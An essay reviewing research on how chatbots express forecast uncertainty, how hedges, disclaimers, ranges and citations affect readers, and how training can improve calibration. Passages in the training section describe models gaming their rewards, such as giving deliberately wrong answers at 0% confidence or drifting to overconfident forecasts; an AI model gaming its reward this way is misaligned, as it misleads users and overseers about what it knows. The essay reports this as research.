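First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. These results fit OpenAI's preference for phrases such as "I think". But when the AI was wrong, even first-person hedges recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its answer.

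Most of the people who saw hedges thought the system had trouble answering the question. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid blame, and someone who reads a hedge that way has little reason to doubt the answer.

Hedges also affect how people read answers that lack them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident ("I'm certain it's...") or plain, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. The effect of a hedge is probably smaller in a real chat, where people have more than the opening words to judge by. Still, "The chance is 15%" may sound confident even without words like "I'm certain".

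The models in that study, tested in 2023, hardly ever hedged unless prompted to. When prompted, they got 47% of their confidently worded answers wrong. GPT-4o did better, but not every later model did. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong across five languages, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama models from 2024. GPT-4o got about 22% of all the questions wrong, so its strong wording was only a modest sign of accuracy.

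Newer models still use hedges inconsistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether words such as "perhaps" have a consistent meaning for each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measured a model's confidence by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence that went with a given hedge from GPT-5 on one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set.

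For most models, the hedges ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but largely because the researchers counted "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

More detailed signals of doubt don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with different displays of the model's uncertainty. A single score for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers, but it didn't change how often they agreed with the AI or how often they were right. When the display highlighted uncertain words, people agreed with the AI more often (73% against 67% with no display). When it showed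 a score for each step of the reasoning, they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, and the researchers suggest this was because they felt able to judge the answer without outside help. None of the displays improved accuracy.

Companies have some reason to keep hedges rare. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. Zhou and colleagues found that, in data used to train models, hedged text was more common in the answers human raters rejected than in those they chose. But Warren and colleagues found that when people learned whether an answer was right, their trust fell slightly more if the chatbot had expressed high confidence. Someone who asks about a war in 2040 will wait years to learn whether the chatbot was right, so sounding sure won't reduce their trust in this way before then.

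A hedge also means something different in a forecast. In "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott", it means that the answer may be wrong. In "I'm not sure, but 15%", the number already expresses uncertainty about the event, so the hedge can only mean that the 15% has little support. A chatbot could say that directly with "This is a guess, and I have no track record on questions like it."

### Warnings on every answer

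Readers can't use a disclaimer that appears under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", to work out which answers to doubt. The same words appear under a forecast of tomorrow's weather and a forecast of the end of the world. The disclaimer could still make people more careful in general, and some experiments have found that it does.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people detected 57% of major fabrications when they were warned and 48% when they were not, and they judged genuine text equally well either way. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify the AI's advice. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw the reminder kept their own answer against bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without it, and they took good advice at least as often. But the reminder did not reliably improve how people used advice when estimating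 quantities, such as a number of chickpeas, and a probability is closer to that kind of estimate than to a logic question.

Each participant answered only two questions of each kind, which is too few to get used to a warning. The researchers caution that the effect might fade as people learn to ignore warnings they see constantly.

Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust, but did little to change how convinced they were that they were in the right. Flattery about a quarrel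 is very different from a forecast, so this result is only a reason to measure people's beliefs as well as their trust.

Todkar (2026) reports in *The Transparency Trap* that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The evidence is thin because the study had only 52 participants and relied on their own ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.26 from those who saw a large one at the top.

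It is a reasonable guess that blanket disclaimers lose their effect over time, but none of these experiments followed people for weeks. Two findings support the guess. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, in line with how people use the two languages, and that bilingual people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese. In another part of the study by Zhou and colleagues, hedges appeared only on wrong answers and people got feedback after each question. After about 20 rounds, they relied on hedged answers only about 1% of the time. People can learn to use a hedge when it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, but a permanent disclaimer can't do this because it appears on every answer.

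### Ranges

If a chatbot puts the chance of a war at 10–20%, the range could mean several things:

| What the range might be | How to produce it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated answers | Ask the same model many times | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Disagreement among sources | Collect market prices, surveys and published forecasts | Mistakes the sources share |
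| A guess about a guess | Write two numbers instead of one | Possibly everything, since nothing ties it to data |

If a chatbot's range comes without an explanation, the last possibility is the safest assumption. Grok's 75–85% for Trump came with no explanation of what the range represented, and some other chatbots' answers fell well outside it.

If a model gives 95% ranges for many quantities, about 95% of the ranges should contain the right value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up. The models' ranges contained the right value less often than claimed. When the researchers asked for a higher confidence level, the share of correct ranges often levelled off well below the target.

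The paper's explanation is that the models behave as if the more extreme values did not exist. Suppose a model considers only the middle 70% of the values it should. Its 90% range will contain the truth 0.9 × 70% = 63% of the time, and its 99% range only about 69%. Asking such a model for a higher level of certainty barely widens its range. Ranges in forecasts can fail in a similar way, as they did for measles cases 20 weeks ahead.

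A range around the probability of a single event can't be tested like this. The war either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether its probability was between 10% and 20%. The range also doesn't matter for a single bet. Someone who thinks 10% and 20% are equally likely to be the right probability should bet as if it were 15%.

A range shows how far new evidence should move a forecast. Suppose two forecasters both say 20%. The first has studied 100 similar crises, 20 of which led to war, and the second has studied ten, two of which did. Reasonable ranges would be about 14–27% for the first and 4–43% for the second. If the next crisis leads to war, the first forecaster should move to 21 out of 101, or 21%, and the second to 3 out of 11, or 27%. The caveat in "20%, but this could easily change" is useful to the user if the chatbot's evidence really is as limited as the second forecaster's.

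Writers can also easily quote only one end of a wide range, as Newsweek did with Grok's. Someone who wanted to alarm readers could truthfully write that the second forecaster's estimate was "as high as 43%".

### Citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that links raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the links were random. The 303 participants could ask anything they liked, and saw answers with no links, one or five relevant links, or links chosen at random from other people's questions. Relevant links raised trust more than random ones, but five links raised trust no more than one did.

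Of the 197 participants who saw links, 83 checked at least one, but they checked links for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking a link meant only holding the mouse over it to see the address. When participants checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than answers without links.

Sources helped more in a second experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The links given as sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

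| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The wrong answers were convincing because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Here too, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Accuracy was 60% when people clicked and 49% when they didn't, though this may be because more careful people click more.

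The two experiments are compatible. Good links help because they sometimes contradict the chatbot and readers can notice, but chatbots don't always give good links. The second study cites a 2023 human evaluation of AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, which found that the engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. About three-quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Current systems may do better.

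A further difficulty with forecasts is that no web page contains the right answer, so even a careful reader who opens every link can't catch a wrong forecast. A news report may confirm that two countries have moved troops to their border, but it doesn't show whether 15% is a better forecast than 5%. A link can even lead to a source that gives a different number, as it would have if Sonar Pro had cited the published 18% estimate beside its vote for 4–8%.

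To support the number itself, a chatbot has to show how often such events have happened and over what period, current estimates from markets or forecasters, and which assumptions matter most. Readers can check the past frequency and the current estimates, and if they disagree with an assumption, they can work out their own number. Showing this information also exposes mistakes. In the experiment with links and explanations, people agreed with a wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% when the explanation contradicted itself, although only three explanations did. But a consistent explanation for a bad number will probably persuade more people than the number alone.

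### One question, two answers

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a chatbot whether India and Pakistan will be at war by the end of 2027. The chatbot could just say "12%", or it could give the answer below. The history in that answer is real, but the market price, the group's forecast and all the chatbot's estimates, including the 12%, are invented.

> My rough guess is a 2–5% chance that fighting between Indian and Pakistani forces kills at least 1,000 people during 2027. The two countries fought four wars of about that size between 1947 and 2025, or one every 20 years, which gives the 5%. Only one of the four came after 1971, which gives the 2%. The fighting in May 2025 was much smaller. On December 1, Market A priced a similar question at 4%, and the forecasters at Group B said 3%. If a major attack in Kashmir led India to mobilize its army, I would raise my estimate to about 10%.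 I have no track record on questions like this.

The two answers may be consistent. If "war" includes any exchange of missile strikes, the fighting in May 2025 counts, and 12% could be a sensible estimate. Someone who got only the number can't know whether the chatbot used that definition.

The range in the second answer also has a stated meaning. Its ends are base rates from two periods, and the reader can decide which period is the better guide to 2027. A reader who thinks nuclear weapons have permanently changed the relationship will prefer the lower figure, while one who thinks May 2025 marked a return to older habits may want to go above the higher one. Both can decide without relying on the chatbot's judgment, because they need only the history it cites, which is easy to check.

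The longer answer could still mislead. If Market A had hardly any traders, its 4% would be little better than another guess. And if the forecasters at Group B had based their figure on Market A's, it would add no independent evidence.

### Which caveats survive quotation

The second answer is short enough to fit in a screenshot. Most of it would never reach a headline.

| Part of the answer | In a screenshot | In a headline |
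|---|---|---|
| "Probably not" | Survives | Could be the headline |
| Definition of war | Survives | Becomes "war" |
| Deadline | Survives | Has a fair chance |
| Range | Survives | May lose one end |
| Base rates | Survive | Lost |
| Market and expert forecasts | Survive if named in words | Lost |
| What would change the estimate | Survives unless cropped | Lost, or becomes the story |

Readers can't click links in a screenshot, so the chatbot should name its sources and their dates in the text. An editor could also turn the sentence about a major attack into "AI sees 10% chance of war" by leaving out the condition. A chatbot likely to be quoted might say only that such an attack would raise the estimate, and give the second number to users who ask.

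Putting a caveat in the same sentence as the number helps keep the caveat from being lost, but it isn't enough. Grok's hedge was in the same sentence as its 75–85%, and Raw Story still cut the hedge. A separate clause is easy to remove, whether it comes before or after the number.

Caveats are harder to remove when the sentence doesn't work without them. In "my rough guess is a 2–5% chance that fighting kills at least 1,000 people", "guess" is the subject and the percentage refers to a specific definition of war. A writer can still paraphrase this as "AI says 5% chance of war", but can't produce that claim just by trimming the quotation.

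People tend to copy the top of an answer, so the best safeguard when an event is unlikely may be to begin with the conclusion, much as AFP put the chatbots' doubt in its headline about the next pope. "Probably not" is accurate even when quoted alone, while "There is a 5% chance of war" is accurate but emphasizes war. No known experiment has tested which wordings people keep when they share a chatbot's answer. Researchers could run one cheaply by asking people to write a headline or a post about different versions and counting what they kept.

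### What to report with the number

Anyone who repeats a chatbot's percentage can restore much of the information a screenshot leaves out. Opinion polls offer a model, because their results also depend heavily on who asked what, and when. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body, expects pollsters to disclose their exact questions, their dates, how they chose people, how many answered and who paid. Since 1977, French law has required anyone who first publishes an election poll to give several of these details.

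| For a poll | For a chatbot's percentage |
|---|---|
| Exact wording of the question | The full prompt, and any earlier messages in the chat |
| Who conducted it and who paid | The model and version, whether it searched the web, and who asked |
| Dates of the interviews | Date of the answer |
| Number of people interviewed | Number of attempts, and the result of each |
| Margin of error | Lowest and highest answers |
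| Which election it concerns | The event, the deadline and the rule for deciding whether it happened |

A thousand answers from one model are closer to one opinion repeated than to the thousand opinions collected in a poll of a thousand people. The reason to report every attempt is to stop people from publishing only the most striking one. A journalist who plans to ask five times should set that number beforehand and report the middle answer.

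The last row matters most. If a story gives the model, the date and the prompt, but the prompt was "will there be a war?", readers can repeat the experiment and still not know what the number means. The journalist should ask the model a more specific question before publishing a number.

A news story can include all of this in two sentences. With invented figures, it might read: "We asked the chatbot five times on December 3, with web search on, how likely it was that fighting between India and Pakistan would kill at least 1,000 people in 2027. Its answers ranged from 2% to 6%, with 4% in the middle." The story should also give the model's name and version, and it can link to the full prompt.

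A preacher who can't read out a methods section can still give the essentials in ordinary speech: "Last Tuesday I asked a chatbot how likely a war was next year. I asked five times, and it usually guessed about 4%." Listeners then know that the number was a machine's guess and that the preacher didn't pick the most frightening answer. They still don't know what counted as a war, so anyone who wants to build a sermon on the number should explain that too.

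## Can training make the stated number better?

Improving the number itself requires changing the model, though better wording can help readers see how little support the number has. Researchers have trained models to give much better calibrated probabilities on questions like those used in training, but the gains on other subjects are smaller and less reliable. Ordinary training often makes models more overconfident.

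### Why guessing pays

Developers judge models largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that guessing on such a test can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

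"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is exactly 75% sure then expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from "I don't know".

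Right-or-wrong grading also ignores any percentage given with the answer. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates many answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on being right, "Yes, 95%" and "Yes, 55%" get the same reward. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns that such training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. Training on human preferences can add to the problem, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains.

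The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). After the first stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options in a multiple-choice test closely matched how often each was right, but the match was much worse after the later stages. These were internal probabilities, not stated ones, and this kind of damage may be easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) largely fixed a similar problem in another model with one adjustment that made all its probabilities less extreme. At the paper's setting, a 95% probability for one of two options becomes 76%.

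Evidence from newer models also suggests that preference training harms calibration, but much of it comes from small open models. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), preference-trained versions of models such as Llama 3.1 became better calibrated after extra training aimed at calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training still harms calibration, but cites the GPT-4 report as support. It also cites a newer finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Comparing current chatbots before and after this training, as was done for GPT-4, would show whether they have the problem.

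### Making honesty pay

The Brier score already rewards a model for stating its actual estimate. If a model estimates that an event has a 60% chance and states *q*, its expected score is 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* is 60%. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack it. If the penalty were the difference between *q* and the outcome (1 or 0) instead of the square of that difference, the expected penalty would be 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.6 − 0.2*q*, and the model would do best by stating 100%.

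Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into training. Their reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model honestly says so, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This grows with *p*, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for being right, the reward would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is as high when *p* is 0 as when it is 1. The model could give an answer it was sure was wrong, state 0% confidence and get the top reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model trained without that point had 0% accuracy and a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.005 on medium-difficulty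 questions. With the point included, it answered 63% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.04.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

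| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward seems to have produced something close to a model that gets 63% right and claims 100% confidence every time, which would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error on similar questions, but on other subjects the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on similar questions only to 0.34.

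### Training on resolved questions

For a yes/no forecast, the Brier score can be the only reward used in training. Someone else chooses the event, so the model can't improve its score by picking one that is sure not to happen.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. The model saw each question once, in date order, with earlier news headlines. The team then tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its answers to each. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Its calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1. Polymarket's own prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

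Even with a proper scoring rule, training can favor overconfident forecasts if the algorithm rescales the scores. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model make several forecasts for each question, then rescales their rewards so that every question counts about equally. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and the model forecasts 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19. When nine out of ten such events happen, the 90% forecast does better overall, by 0.19 to 0.09. But if the algorithm ignores the size of each difference, the 100% forecast does better, because it scores higher on nine of the ten events. With the rescaling and no other safeguards, 39% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%. Without the rescaling, 8% were, although some answers now contained gibberish.

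A later study, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained a larger model on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The starting Brier score was very poor, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But the trained model also beat a model seven times its size that did not get this training, which had a Brier score of 0.211. Most of the researchers on the two studies work at Lightning Rod Labs, which developed the method, though the company has published the later model and its data for others to check.

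In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. More than 40% of the questions they initially selected gave away the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. Rewarding the model only for right answers hurt its calibration. With only a Brier reward, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, a milder version of giving deliberately wrong answers. Combining the two rewards worked best and cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

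The resulting model was also better calibrated on trivia and science tests, and its forecasts for events up to 2028 contradicted each other less. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 yes/no questions to the training set.

Training on real outcomes is slow because the events have to happen first. *FutureWorld* (2026) asks models about events that are still undecided and rewards them once the answers are known. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by treating the current market price as the right answer. This also removes the luck in any single outcome, but the model learns the market's mistakes.

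### Scoring what readers come to believe

A well-calibrated percentage is of little use if the rest of a long answer misleads the reader. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded a model for how accurately readers could forecast from its answers. They first taught Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". A second model, standing in for the reader, then used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was higher when the second model gave more probability to the right answer.

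Human readers who were told to set aside what they already knew made better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions. It also carried over to biographies, with some odd results. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a South African Formula One designer, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland".

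These readers saw the whole paragraph. Developers could adapt the method to quotation by showing the second model only a headline or the first sentence and rewarding the chatbot based on the probabilities that reader assigns, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Correcting a chatbot's number afterward is cheaper than retraining the chatbot. The *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator*, which Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, introduced in May 2026, learns from how much human forecasters disagree as well as from what happened. It works like this:

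1. A chatbot gives an initial forecast, say 20%.
2. A separate, small language model (about a billion parameters) reads the question and the 20%. It sees no news and none of the chatbot's reasoning.
3. The small model predicts a distribution over probabilities, showing how plausible it finds 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. The basic shape is a *Beta distribution*, which two numbers, α and β, describe. Its mean is α/(α + β).
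4. During training, the outcome scores the mean. This can't teach the model how wide the distribution should be. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60% and get the same score, but their standard deviations are 20 points and 7 points.
5. Human forecasts supply the missing information. Training also penalizes the model when its distribution differs from the spread of people's forecasts on the same question.
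6. The model combines five Beta distributions, so it can represent a crowd split into camps. With 70% of the weight on a camp around 10% and 30% on one around 60%, the mean is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.
7. The calibrator reports the mean as its corrected forecast. The spread shows how unsure it is of that number, and forecasts with a wider spread did tend to have larger errors.

Polymarket doesn't provide individual forecasts, so the researchers used the spread of its prices over time instead. This is a rough substitute, because a price that moves from 20% to 80% after some news looks like disagreement even if traders agreed throughout.

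The data were 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, with 1,614 of the latest kept for testing. The calibrator improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125 and their calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. The human crowd's Brier score was 0.061, but people could follow the news while the questions were open.

*Platt scaling*, which applies one formula with two adjustable numbers to every forecast, achieved most of that gain without the new method, scoring 0.129. The calibrator scored 0.128 when it learned only from outcomes, so the human forecasts improved its score by about 0.003. Someone who knew that 83% of the test questions resolved as no could have answered 17% every time and scored 0.141, better than uncorrected Claude.

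The advantage was clearer on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a site the calibrator had not trained on. The table compares ways of improving the forecasts of Qwen3-32B, an open model. *Isotonic regression*, another general correction, can change the percentages but never reverse their order.

| Method | Brier, familiar sites | Calibration error | Brier, Kalshi | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
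| No correction | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| *Future-as-Label* training | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

The calibrator had an advantage over the *Future-as-Label* model on the familiar sites because it had trained on questions from them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing trained forecasters and separate calibrators with the same data, base model and computing budget, which this test did not do.

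### Where better training runs out

On Kalshi, both general corrections made the forecasts worse. Such a correction learns a model's average error and applies the same adjustment to every subject. Suppose events that a model puts at 80% happen 60% of the time in politics, so the correction turns 80% into 60%. If 80% was already right for sports, the correction adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the model's expected Brier score there. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator uses the question's text and can treat subjects differently, but it has only been tested on ordinary forecasting questions.

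All the outcome-based methods need questions that resolve, and the questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks. Questions about human extinction or whether Trump is a Russian asset provide no outcome to train on. Very small risks are a problem even when outcomes are available. The *Future-as-Label* model could not output a probability below 0.1%, because the researchers set that limit to keep training stable.

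The calibrator did about as well when it learned from human forecasts alone, without outcomes, so someone could train it on surveys about extinction. But this worked because the crowd forecast well, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions. When Dai and colleagues moved every human forecast halfway toward 50%, the calibrator's score with Claude worsened from 0.126 to 0.157, which was worse than no correction. Nobody can check whether the crowd's forecasts about extinction are biased in this way, so the calibrator's output would be a summary of opinion that looked like a tested forecast.

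Better-calibrated probabilities can also mislead people who trust them too much, a risk that *DiCal* (2026) raises about its own calibration method. If a company advertises that its chatbot is well calibrated, people may assume this applies to forecasts about the end of the world as well as next month's elections. A company that publishes a calibration score should therefore list the kinds of question the score covers and train the chatbot to say when a question isn't one of them.
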